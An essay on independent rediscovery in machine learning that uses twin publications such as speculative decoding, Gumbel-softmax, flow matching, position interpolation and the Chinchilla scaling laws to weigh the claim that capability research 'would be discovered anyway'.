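# Independent rediscovery in machine learning and the decision to publish capability analysis

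## What "it would be discovered anyway" claims

Researchers sometimes reach the same result independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Darwin and Wallace did with evolution by natural selection. Historians of science call this multiple discovery. Machine learning researchers often appeal to it to defend publishing. They admit that their paper might help someone build a more powerful AI system, but argue that another group would soon have found the same thing.

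Suppose an AI safety researcher has figured out why a certain training method works. The explanation could help colleagues predict how systems trained this way will behave, but it could also help a company train a stronger system. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) discusses whether to publish such findings, focusing on research that tries to work out, piece by piece, how a trained system computes its answers. The researcher could share the explanation privately with a few trusted people, post it on a specialist forum, put a paper in a public archive or submit it to a conference. The wider the audience, the larger the share of readers who care more about making systems capable than about making them safe. Nobody can reliably take an idea back once it is on the internet. The researcher asks a colleague for advice, and the colleague says the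 explanation would be discovered anyway.

### Four claims in one answer

The colleague is asserting several things at once:

1. Someone else will find the result.
2. They will find it soon.
3. The same people will then have it as if the author had posted it.
4. The author's choice makes no difference to any of this.

The claim that someone else will find the result is the easiest of these to grant, and the only one about whether the discovery will happen. Given unlimited time, other people would probably find most true and useful results again. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts the case, which the American sociologist Robert Merton used. But the fact that others repeated Cavendish's work doesn't show how long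 science went without it. The researcher with the unposted explanation faces a similar question of timing, since the world will have the explanation either now or later, and how much later matters a great deal.

The claim that a result "would be discovered anyway" can be true whether the next group would have found it in three weeks or in six years. This time between the first discovery of a result and the next independent one is the rediscovery gap, and it helps determine how much difference publishing makes. The speed-up is how much earlier others have a result because one group published it. If a group publishes on the day of discovery, and the next group would have done the same, the speed-up equals the rediscovery gap, and anyone building safeguards loses that much time to prepare.

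Publishing a finding can move the field forward by more than the gap between its discovery and rediscovery, because the second discoverer may tell no one. If the next group to find the explanation is a company that keeps it private, the rest of the field still lacks it when the gap ends. Publication can also achieve less than its author expects. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that scientists have often published a finding that nobody noticed until somebody else made it again. The date of a discovery, or even of its publication, therefore doesn't establish who was able to use the result.

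The colleague can conclude that the choice to publish makes no difference only if the gap between the two discoveries is close to zero and the second group would tell the same people. The author can also shorten that gap by announcing that an explanation exists while withholding it, since the announcement gives other groups a reason to look for it and some confidence that they will succeed.

### Independent discovery and its lookalikes

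Groups can end up with the same result in several ways, most of which give little evidence of what would have happened if the first group had not shared it.

Independent discovery means that a group reaches a result without having learned it from another group that already had it. The groups may build on the same earlier papers, and they do not have to reach the result at the same time. For example, two neighbours who have never spoken might each work out that the quickest walk to the station runs through the churchyard. Their discoveries are independent even if they used the same street map and one found the route later than the other.

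Replication means that a group reproduces a result it knows someone else has obtained. A diner who likes a restaurant's soup and cooks at home until the taste matches has replicated the soup. The time this took measures how hard the soup is to make for someone who already knows how it should taste. It doesn't measure how long the diner would have taken to think of the soup independently, which they might never have done.

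In incremental research, a group makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets something comparable or better. Similarly, a baker might follow a printed recipe but swap some of the wheat flour for rye. The rye loaf may sell as well as the original, and an observer counting similar loaves might record two inventions of the bread, even though the baker started from the recipe.

A hint is information that a result exists or is possible, without the method. Someone who gives up on a crossword, suspecting a misprint, may go back and finish it in twenty minutes after hearing that a friend has solved it. The friend gave no answers, but the solver would not have tried again without the news, so those twenty minutes are a poor guide to how long an unprompted solution would have taken. Hints make the historical record hard to interpret for the same reason. The second group did work out the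 method, and may say so in good faith, but it had already learned from the first group's announcement that the search was worth the effort.

### The list of 1922 and Merton's argument

The systematic study of multiple discovery is about a century old. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which based its answer largely on a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's summary. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, says they gathered the cases, which date from 1420 to 1901, from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat. At least six claimed to have applied electricity to the railroad independently, which led Ogburn and Thomas to ask: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad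 inevitable?" On this view, somebody will combine the parts once they exist, so the particular inventor hardly matters.

Merton went further in a 1961 paper, where he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning discoveries made independently more than once, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He thought these usually occurred because someone had published first and the others had stopped. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton found support for this in scientists' worry about priority, which he attributed to their expecting a rival to make the same discovery. Merton also argued that other scientists would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them to do it.

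Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* states an objection that applies to anyone using this material to defend a decision to publish. A list of famous simultaneous discoveries shows that they happen but not how often, because the people who compile such lists don't look for ideas that only one person had. Studies that try to count both mostly find simultaneous discovery in a few per cent of cases or fewer, with higher rates for ideas whose importance is obvious in advance.

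Under Merton's reversal, every solitary discovery is a multiple that publication cut short, so no solitary discovery can count against the theory. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on Kelly's website, concedes that proving inevitability convincingly would require running history more than once.

Merton was more careful about this than many people who repeat the conclusion. In the 1963 paper he warned that inevitability holds only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know which scientists solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. Merton argued that if a funding agency tries to avoid duplication by paying one team where several would have worked, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". The colleague's answer is weakest on timing, and some discoveries do seem to have come late.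 *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) coined the term "postmature" for discoveries that look delayed in retrospect, and examined whether the discovery of sex in bacteria was one of them.

### Why machine learning is easier to date

Many of the results at issue today concern language models. A language model is a program that estimates which word, or fragment of a word, comes next in a text, and it can write whole documents by repeating this step. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts a huge collection of text more accurately. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text.

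The compute needed for a discovery limits who can make it. Thousands of people can test an idea if one machine is enough to show that it works. If an effect appears only in the largest models, only the few organisations that can afford to train one can discover it, and the chance of a quick second discovery depends on what those organisations are trying.

Ogburn and Thomas had to search through letters to establish who had done what and when. Machine learning researchers leave a better record because they routinely post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, as preprints, which are papers made public before, or without, formal review by other scientists. The archive records the day the first version was submitted, and it keeps and dates each later version. A historian can therefore order two preprints by day and check whether a claim was in the original or was added in a revision after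 a rival's paper came out.

These dates show when authors made a result public, which may be long after they found it. A second group that finds the result in between, during the disclosure window, cannot have taken it from the published paper. A group that reports it later may have found it independently or read the paper, and a historian will often struggle to tell which. Laboratories also sometimes publish elsewhere before posting to arXiv. The AI company Anthropic released *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) on 8 March 2022, but the paper reached arXiv only in September. A reader who relied on the arXiv date could mistake a paper that borrowed the idea that summer for an earlier, independent discovery.

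### Analysis that warns and accelerates

That paper is also a good example of capability analysis, meaning work that measures, explains or predicts what AI systems can do. It includes formulas that relate a model's size and compute to its prediction error, tests of whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, and explanations of why a method works. This work is relevant to safety when it helps people foresee or prevent harm.

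In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it without any change to its parameters. Olsson and colleagues traced much of it to small components they call induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the model more likely to repeat the word that followed it. If a text contains "the cat sat" and later reaches "the cat", the head makes "sat" more likely.

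The team studied 34 models during training. Induction heads formed in the same short period when in-context learning suddenly improved. When the team changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement moved with them. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The team acknowledged that the evidence for large models was mostly correlational, but Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) still treat the mechanism as particularly important in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*.

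The authors gave safety as their motive. A model that gains an ability suddenly might gain a dangerous one the same way, and studying one such jump closely could help people anticipate others.

Less than ten months after the paper appeared, another group had used it to design a new kind of model. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why state space models were worse at language than the transformer, the standard design for language models. State space models carry a running summary of the text forward, so they need less computation than the transformer to handle long documents. The group tested models on two toy tasks, one named after the induction head and the other called associative recall, in which a model must remember which value went with which key. On the induction task, a small transformer scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored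 35.6% and 6.8%. Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing designs had trouble recalling earlier items and comparing items across a text, and they built a layer, H3, to do both. H3 scored 100% on the induction task and nearly matched the transformer on ordinary web text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for the transformer and 24.0 and 24.9 for the older designs.

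People disagree about how much this mattered. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay called Anthropic's line of work great but expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful". In a later forum discussion, *Interpretability externalities case study*, one of the essay's two authors answered that, as far as he knew, no advance of this kind had lasted as models grew. He did not conclude that publishing was safe, because so few advances of any sort last that each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could be very large. The discussion also came too soon after H3 to judge how later designs might use it. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that an analysis good enough to help much with safety will also be good enough to help much with capability.

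Neither side in that exchange estimated how long the H3 group would have taken without Anthropic's paper. In the H3 paper, Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall task to a different, earlier source, so part of what they needed was already in print. They might have reached the same diagnosis from there, but the paper doesn't indicate whether that would have taken a month or several years.

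## Methods published by two or more groups within months

Some methods provide better evidence than H3 of how long a second discovery takes, because a second group was already close to finishing when the first paper appeared and published its own version soon afterwards.

These cases are the best support for the claim that someone else would soon have found the same thing. Most of the evidence that the groups worked independently comes from the authors, who typically describe the other paper as "concurrent" in a sentence or two. They have an interest in saying so, since otherwise they look like followers. Their claim is more credible if the other group confirms it, or if the papers came out too close together for either group to have read the other's paper before producing its own. Unless otherwise noted, the dates below are those of the first arXiv versions.

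### How speculative decoding works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer has to move all the model's parameters from memory to its processors, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Checking several proposed tokens at once therefore takes about as long as generating one, because the computer moves the parameters only once.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. The system keeps the guesses before the first failure and replaces the failed one. If every guess passes, the system gets one more token from the same pass.

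It is difficult to do this without changing what the large model would have produced. The large model gives every possible next token a probability, and the system usually draws one at random, so the rule for accepting guesses must leave those probabilities exactly as they were.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured a cup of" and only three words can follow:

| Next word | Large model's probability | Small model's probability | Guessed and kept | Added after a rejection | Final probability |
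|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| milk | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The system always keeps a guess that the large model rates at least as probable as the small model does, so it keeps every "coffee" and every "milk". The small model proposes "tea" too often, so the system keeps that guess with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%, and rejects "tea" in 20% of all draws. After a rejection, it draws again from the words that the small model underrated, in proportion to the shortfall. Coffee and milk are each short by 0.1, so they split the rejected draws equally. The final column matches the large model's probabilities exactly. The same calculation works for any pair of models, and a bad small model only makes the process slower.

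In this example the system keeps 80% of the guesses. If that rate held for every token and the small model guessed five at a time, each pass of the large model would yield an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵ = 3.69 tokens. The first term is the token that every pass yields even if no guesses are kept, and each later term is the probability that all the guesses up to that point are kept. With an acceptance rate *a* and *k* guesses, the sum is (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*). If the small model's running time is negligible, the system generates text 3.69 times as fast. It does about 1.63 times as much arithmetic, because it discards some of the checking.

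### Two teams, one rule

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), of Google Research, published this method on 30 November 2022 in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. On English-to-German translation, they used a 77-million-parameter model to speed up an 11-billion-parameter one. The larger model ran 3.4 times as fast when the system always took the most probable token, and 2.6 times as fast when it drew tokens at random.

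On 2 February 2023 a team at DeepMind followed with *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023). They used a 4-billion-parameter model to speed up the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. This made summarization about twice as fast and code generation almost 2.5 times as fast, with no loss of quality on either test.

Both papers use the same acceptance rule, including the second draw after a rejection. Their notation is reversed, with *p* standing for the large model at Google and the small one at DeepMind, which is a small sign that neither team copied the other. The DeepMind team wrote that it had worked "concurrently and independently" and that the core idea was the same. In a later version of their paper, Leviathan and colleagues called the DeepMind work "an independent implementation", which is a slightly weaker claim because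 a group can write its own implementation of an idea it has read about.

The teams used the same rule but did different work around it. Leviathan and colleagues derived formulas for the acceptance rate and the best number of guesses, and they used existing small models. Chen and colleagues at DeepMind had to run Chinchilla across 16 chips. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model runs more slowly on 16 chips than on four because the chips spend too long communicating. The DeepMind team therefore trained a wide model with only eight layers, which took 1.8 milliseconds per token, compared with 14.1 for Chinchilla.

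Two groups published the same acceptance rule within 64 days of each other, but only the DeepMind paper explains how to design a small model for a large one that runs on 16 chips. We can't infer from Google's having the rule when anyone else would have worked out that design. An author who says "someone else would have found this" may be right about the central idea but wrong about the details that make it useful.

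The 64 days also separate two papers rather than two discoveries, since neither team reported when it first had the rule.

Both teams cite an earlier method, published by Stern and colleagues in 2018, that also guessed several tokens and checked them together. It worked only when the system always took the most probable token, and it required extra training. About four years passed before anyone published a rule for random draws, and then two groups did so within about two months. Language models had grown much larger in between, and the DeepMind paper opens with the cost of running models with more than 500 billion parameters. The problem had probably become expensive enough for several teams to work on it at once. If so, a second group would have taken much longer to find the rule in 2019 than in 2022.

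Google Research and DeepMind also had the same owner, Alphabet, which could have kept speculative decoding secret by stopping both teams from publishing. Outsiders would then have had to wait for a third team to discover it. This case is good evidence that two groups can reach the same result within months, but weaker evidence about how long others would have gone without it.

### Training through a random draw

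Two earlier pairs of papers solved versions of another problem, how to train a neural network that makes a random draw partway through. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter it. A random draw in the middle of the network breaks this calculation. If a network sets the odds for a roll of a die, and the die comes up four, it is not obvious how the four would have changed if the odds had been slightly different.

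Two groups published ways to train a variational autoencoder within a month of each other. In this model, one network compresses an image into a few numbers and another rebuilds the image from them. The first network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for each number, and the system draws the number from that curve. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, published their method on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind, published theirs on 16 January 2014.

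Both groups moved the randomness outside the network. The system draws a number from a fixed standard bell curve, multiplies it by the width and adds the centre. If the draw is 0.5, raising the width by 0.1 raises the result by 0.05, so backpropagation can calculate how changing the width affects the result. The Amsterdam group called its method "auto-encoding variational Bayes" and the DeepMind group called its own "stochastic backpropagation". Kingma and Welling later added a note to their paper saying the DeepMind group had worked independently. Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla published the same step later in 2014, and *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) credits all three groups with introducing it independently.

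This step doesn't help when a network has to pick one of several separate options, such as "cat", "dog" or "horse", because no small change turns one into another. Maddison and his co-authors, at DeepMind and Oxford, published a solution on 2 November 2016. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) presented the same solution a day later. Jang worked at Google Brain, where Gu and Poole were interns.

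Both groups started from an established way of making a random choice, which is to add a particular kind of noise to each option's score and pick the option with the highest result. They replaced the final pick with a rule that gives every option a share. The split depends on a setting called the temperature. Suppose the noisy scores are 2, 1 and 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the shares are about 63%, 23% and 14%. At 0.5 they are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and at 0.1 the first option gets nearly 100%. The shares change smoothly with the scores, so the network can learn from them, and at low temperatures the result is close to picking a single option.

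Jang and colleagues wrote that Maddison's group had "independently discovered" the distribution, and Maddison's group wrote that Jang's had considered the idea concurrently. The methods differ in their objective, the quantity that the network is trained to improve. Maddison's group adjusted the objective for the softer choice, but Jang's group did not, and *The Concrete Distribution* warns that the objective Jang's group used therefore loses a guarantee that this kind of training normally provides. Jang's group also offered a version that makes a hard choice when the network runs and uses the soft one only to calculate the changes to the network.

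The groups also gave different impressions of how well the method worked, so a reader with only one of the papers would have had the same formula but might have judged its importance differently. Jang's group reported that the method beat every rival they tested, often by a wide margin. Maddison's group compared it with a stronger rival that Jang's group had excluded for using several draws at a time. In one set of tests, that rival generally won on simpler networks and lost on more complex ones.

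The papers appeared one day apart, which is too little time for one group to have read the other's paper, repeated the work and written it up, so the groups must have worked independently. The gap was so short because submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference, closed on 4 November 2016. One group could have had the idea months before the other and still published in the same week.

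The groups had also read some of the same papers. Jang's group credits the noise trick to a 1954 book by the mathematician Emil Gumbel and a 2014 paper by Maddison and colleagues. The discoveries were still independent, because that paper didn't contain the new method. But publishing the 2014 paper helped Maddison's rivals, who might otherwise have taken longer.

### Three routes from noise to images

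In autumn 2022, three groups arrived at a simpler way to train image generators. These systems start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. Some earlier versions had to simulate this whole process repeatedly during training, which took a lot of computation.

The new approach avoids the simulation. The system picks a point on the straight line between random noise and a real image, then trains the network to predict the direction and speed of travel at that point. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in the noise and 0.8 in the image, its brightness a quarter of the way along is 0.35, and the correct prediction is the full difference of 0.6. After training on many such examples, the network can start from fresh noise and follow its predictions to a new image.

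Xingchao Liu, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu, at the University of Texas at Austin, published a method for turning noise into data, which they called "rectified flow", on 7 September 2022. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden, at New York University, published it as "stochastic interpolants" on 30 September. On 6 October a group at Meta and the Weizmann Institute published *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which gave the method its usual name. The groups described the path from noise to data in different ways, and the Texas group also showed how to straighten the path so that generation takes fewer steps. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) credits all three groups with the method.

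The publication dates are better evidence than the citations that the groups worked independently. Only 29 days separate the first paper from the third, which is very little time to develop the theory, train image generators and write up the results. The flow matching paper cites the rectified flow paper, but it also cites a paper from 2023, so its reference list comes from a revised version and doesn't show what Lipman's group knew in October 2022. The groups did not share an owner, so no single company could have kept the method from everyone else.

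### A hobbyist and a Meta team

The discovery in this group that required the fewest resources came in June 2023. Meta's LLaMA models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and many people wanted them to handle longer texts. LLaMA keeps track of word order with rotary position embeddings, which rotate the numbers representing each token by an angle that depends on its position. The model was not trained on the rotations for position 3,000, and its output collapses when a text runs that long.

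A hobbyist known as kaiokendev found that scaling down token positions lets a model read longer texts. To read 8,192 tokens, the system divides every position by four, so that position 6,000 becomes 1,500. The model has to adapt to fractional positions, but they all lie within the range used in training. The change takes one line of code, and kaiokendev had described it online by 23 June 2023.

On 27 June a team at Meta published the same method in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023). The team had first trained LLaMA on longer texts without squeezing the positions, but after more than 10,000 training steps the model's usable length had grown only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. With squeezed positions, it reached 32,768 tokens in 1,000 steps. The team also showed mathematically why squeezing is safer. Attention scores,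 which determine how strongly tokens influence each other, can go far out of range at positions beyond those seen in training. The limit on how far they can deviate is about 600 times smaller at positions between familiar ones.

The Meta team wrote that it had learned of kaiokendev's post just before its own release. kaiokendev heard about the paper the day it came out and was surprised that someone else had found the trick at the same time. They had also reached it in different ways. kaiokendev had tried shuffling the positions, shifting them and rescaling the model's attention, with little or only partial success. Meta's team tested models with up to 65 billion parameters on as many as 128 specialised chips, which would have been hard to do in the few days after the post. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later credited both.

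Other hobbyists tried the method as soon as they read about it and found that it also worked with a less compute-intensive form of training. Because they were replicating a published result, their work is less informative about independent rediscovery than kaiokendev's own discovery. At the time of that discovery, LLaMA had been available for about four months, many people had the same problem, and testing a solution took little computing power. Meta would have gained nothing by keeping its version secret, because the method was already public.

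### A crowded idea in 2026

More recent papers suggest that several groups can still converge on an idea, but also show how hard it can be to establish which groups worked independently. In on-policy self-distillation, a language model attempts a problem, and the same model acts as its teacher when given extra information, such as the correct solution. Training then moves the model towards the tokens the teacher would have favoured at each point in the attempt.

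Several methods share this design. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), OPSD gives the teacher a reference solution, SDPO gives it feedback such as the result of running the model's code, and SDFT gives it demonstrations. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) lists SDFT among many works it describes as "concurrent and subsequent" to its own first version.

Groups that publish the same method within months of each other may include some that could not have read the earlier paper and some that could. The shared design shows that the idea was popular, but some groups may have borrowed it from others. Nobody can calculate a rediscovery gap without knowing which groups did.

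### Backpropagation, found repeatedly and ignored

By contrast, researchers developed backpropagation several times over more than a decade. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 worked out the essential calculation while looking for the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. Stuart Dreyfus published a simpler derivation in 1962. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described a general version for computer programs in his Finnish-language master's thesis, where he used it to track rounding errors. Paul Werbos developed the method again in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and had applied it to neural networks by 1982.

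Few neural network researchers noticed the earlier work on backpropagation. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous with a 1986 paper in *Nature*, where they acknowledged that Parker and LeCun had found variants independently.

The field went at least 16 years without a widely used method that someone had already written down in general form. Some of the early authors worked on aircraft or rounding errors and had no reason to address neural network researchers. Computers were also slow, and interest in neural networks fell after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about the limits of the simplest kind. This case fits Merton's observation that scientists often overlook a finding until somebody makes it again.

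People kept rediscovering backpropagation, which supports the view that others will eventually find a useful method, but gives much less support to the claim that they will find it soon. An author today should be slow to assume that a paper will be neglected as the early backpropagation papers were, because language model researchers look for one another's work on the same archive, and hobbyists were using kaiokendev's trick within days.

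### The observed gaps

The table lists the twins for which the dates are clear enough to measure a gap between publications.

| Method | First public dates | Gap | Main evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Kingma and Welling, 20 December 2013; Rezende and colleagues, 16 January 2014 | 27 days | Kingma and Welling's later note; different names |
| Gumbel-softmax, or Concrete, distribution | Maddison and colleagues, 2 November 2016; Jang and colleagues, 3 November 2016 | 1 day | Each group acknowledged the other; no time to copy |
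| Flow matching | Liu and colleagues, 7 September 2022; Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, 30 September 2022; Lipman and colleagues, 6 October 2022 | 23 days, then 6 days | Little time to copy; different descriptions of the path |
| Speculative decoding | Leviathan and colleagues, 30 November 2022; Chen and colleagues at DeepMind, 2 February 2023 | 64 days | DeepMind team's statement, broadly confirmed by Google's; reversed notation |
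| Squeezing rotary positions | kaiokendev, by 23 June 2023; Chen and colleagues at Meta, 27 June 2023 | 4 days or slightly more | Both sides described the work as concurrent; different routes |

Like Ogburn and Thomas's list, this table includes only discoveries made by more than one group, and only those the groups published within months of each other. It therefore cannot show the typical gap between groups' publications of a machine learning result, and any estimate of that gap has to correct for this selection.

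## Compute-optimal scaling and the dispute over explaining it in public

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that laboratories had been making their language models too large and training them on too little text. This was one of the most influential pieces of capability analysis. No other group published the same finding at about that time, although some people believe that rival laboratories had already reached it privately. A few months later, members of an online forum argued over whether explaining the finding to a wider audience had done harm.

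Compute-optimal scaling is the split of a fixed computing budget between model size and training data that gives the lowest prediction error. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of weeks can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a fixed C, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on.

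### Learning curves at Bell Labs, Baidu and OpenAI

For decades, researchers have predicted the results of large training runs from small ones. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and four colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs wanted to avoid training weak classifiers on a full dataset. In *Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence*, they trained each candidate on small samples, plotted its error against the number of examples and extended the curve. They used a power law that levels off at a floor, so each doubling of the data cuts the error above that floor by the same percentage.

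Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found power laws across much of deep learning, which they reported in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of data, using about 50 years of processor time. Most theory predicted that doubling the data would cut the error by at least 29%, but they usually found a cut of between 5% and 22%. Better network designs lowered the error at every data size but did not increase the percentage cut from each doubling.

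The Baidu team's review of earlier learning-curve studies leaves out the Bell Labs paper, which came 24 years before Baidu's. But the review includes theoretical work from the years between them and a 2001 language experiment, all pointing to curves of this kind. Baidu's researchers therefore had other ways to learn of the idea, so the omission doesn't show that the two discoveries were independent.

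In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned such curves into a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Working mainly at OpenAI, they trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of text in proportion to C^0.27. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

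OpenAI's researchers knew of Baidu's work and cited it as among the closest to their own. Dario Amodei, the first author of an earlier Baidu speech study that had found the same pattern, also gave the OpenAI team guidance. However, another group did independently find one part of their result. In September 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a formula that predicts error from model size and dataset size together. Kaplan and colleagues published a similar one in January 2020 and explained in a footnote that the other work appeared after they had finished. OpenAI's team also used its formulas to work out how to divide a computing budget, and this was the part that other laboratories followed, as OpenAI itself did for GPT-3.

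Readers of the 2020 paper had reason to doubt the rule. Baidu had found that data should grow faster than model size, whereas OpenAI found that it should grow more slowly. The OpenAI team pointed out this difference. Both results could be right, because Baidu had looked for the best model for a given dataset and OpenAI for the best use of a given amount of compute.

The published paper also warned, more directly, that the rule would eventually break down. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that if laboratories kept following it, their models would at some point have to predict text better than the formula for limited data allowed, so the paper's own formulas would contradict each other. They put this point at about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations, and cautioned that the true figure might be ten times higher or lower. They suggested that language models might reach their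 best possible performance there. GPT-3 used a little over a third of that amount later the same year, and DeepMind's Gopher used about two thirds.

### DeepMind's correction

By early 2022 the largest models differed greatly in size but hardly at all in the amount of training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three were trained on 270 billion to 300 billion tokens.

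Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested whether this was sensible by training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which one had the lowest error at each level of compute. They also set nine computing budgets, spent each one on models of many sizes, and found the size that did best. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

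L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the prediction error, and E is the error even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little text. The team estimated A, B, E, α and β from the data.

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, compared with OpenAI's 0.73. DeepMind therefore concluded that the best model size (N) and amount of training text (D) both grow roughly in proportion to C^0.50, where C is compute. Under this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute would make its model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text.

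The team's projections work out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so N is the square root of C/120. For a budget of 5.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly what DeepMind spent on Gopher, this gives about 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. OpenAI's fitted formula would have recommended a model more than ten times as large:

| At about 5.8 × 10²³ operations | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
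|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule, taken literally | 810 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| Gopher, as DeepMind trained it | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| DeepMind's rule | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

DeepMind then trained the model in the last row and called it Chinchilla, which is also the usual name for the rule. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. In a 2021 forecasting exercise, 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla also took much less compute to run, because it was a quarter of Gopher's size. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable large-scale runs, but Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test they tried.

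### Why the two rules differed

Researchers took longer to explain the error than to correct it. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it mainly to the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers usually lower the rate during training, and a model does best if it reaches its lowest point just as training ends. OpenAI had used the same long schedule for every run, so measurements taken partway through underestimated how well a shorter run would have done with a schedule matched to its length.

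*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found a simpler cause. OpenAI had left embedding parameters, which turn each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, out of its parameter counts. These are a tiny share of a large model but half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, and many of OpenAI's models were small. Pearce and Song took DeepMind's formula, removed the embedding parameters and restricted the calculation to the model sizes OpenAI had used. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the estimates used for the constants. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

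Also in June 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues published *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced OpenAI's approach and corrected one feature at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent started at 0.84, close to the 0.88 that OpenAI had found before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Counting the computation in the model's last layer reduced it to 0.71. OpenAI had also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.6 billion tokens, which was too slow for small models, and shortening this warm-up reduced the exponent to 0.60. Matching the later fall in the learning rate to the length of each run, as DeepMind had recommended, only reduced it to 0.57. Choosing the batch size and other settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, even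 with a constant learning rate. DeepMind had corrected OpenAI's scaling rule, but its explanation of OpenAI's error was largely wrong.

These papers are another case of independent discovery. Porian and colleagues describe Pearce and Song's paper as "concurrent and independent", and Pearce and Song also call the Porian paper concurrent. The two groups agree about the uncounted computation, but only Porian's group found the problem with the warm-up.

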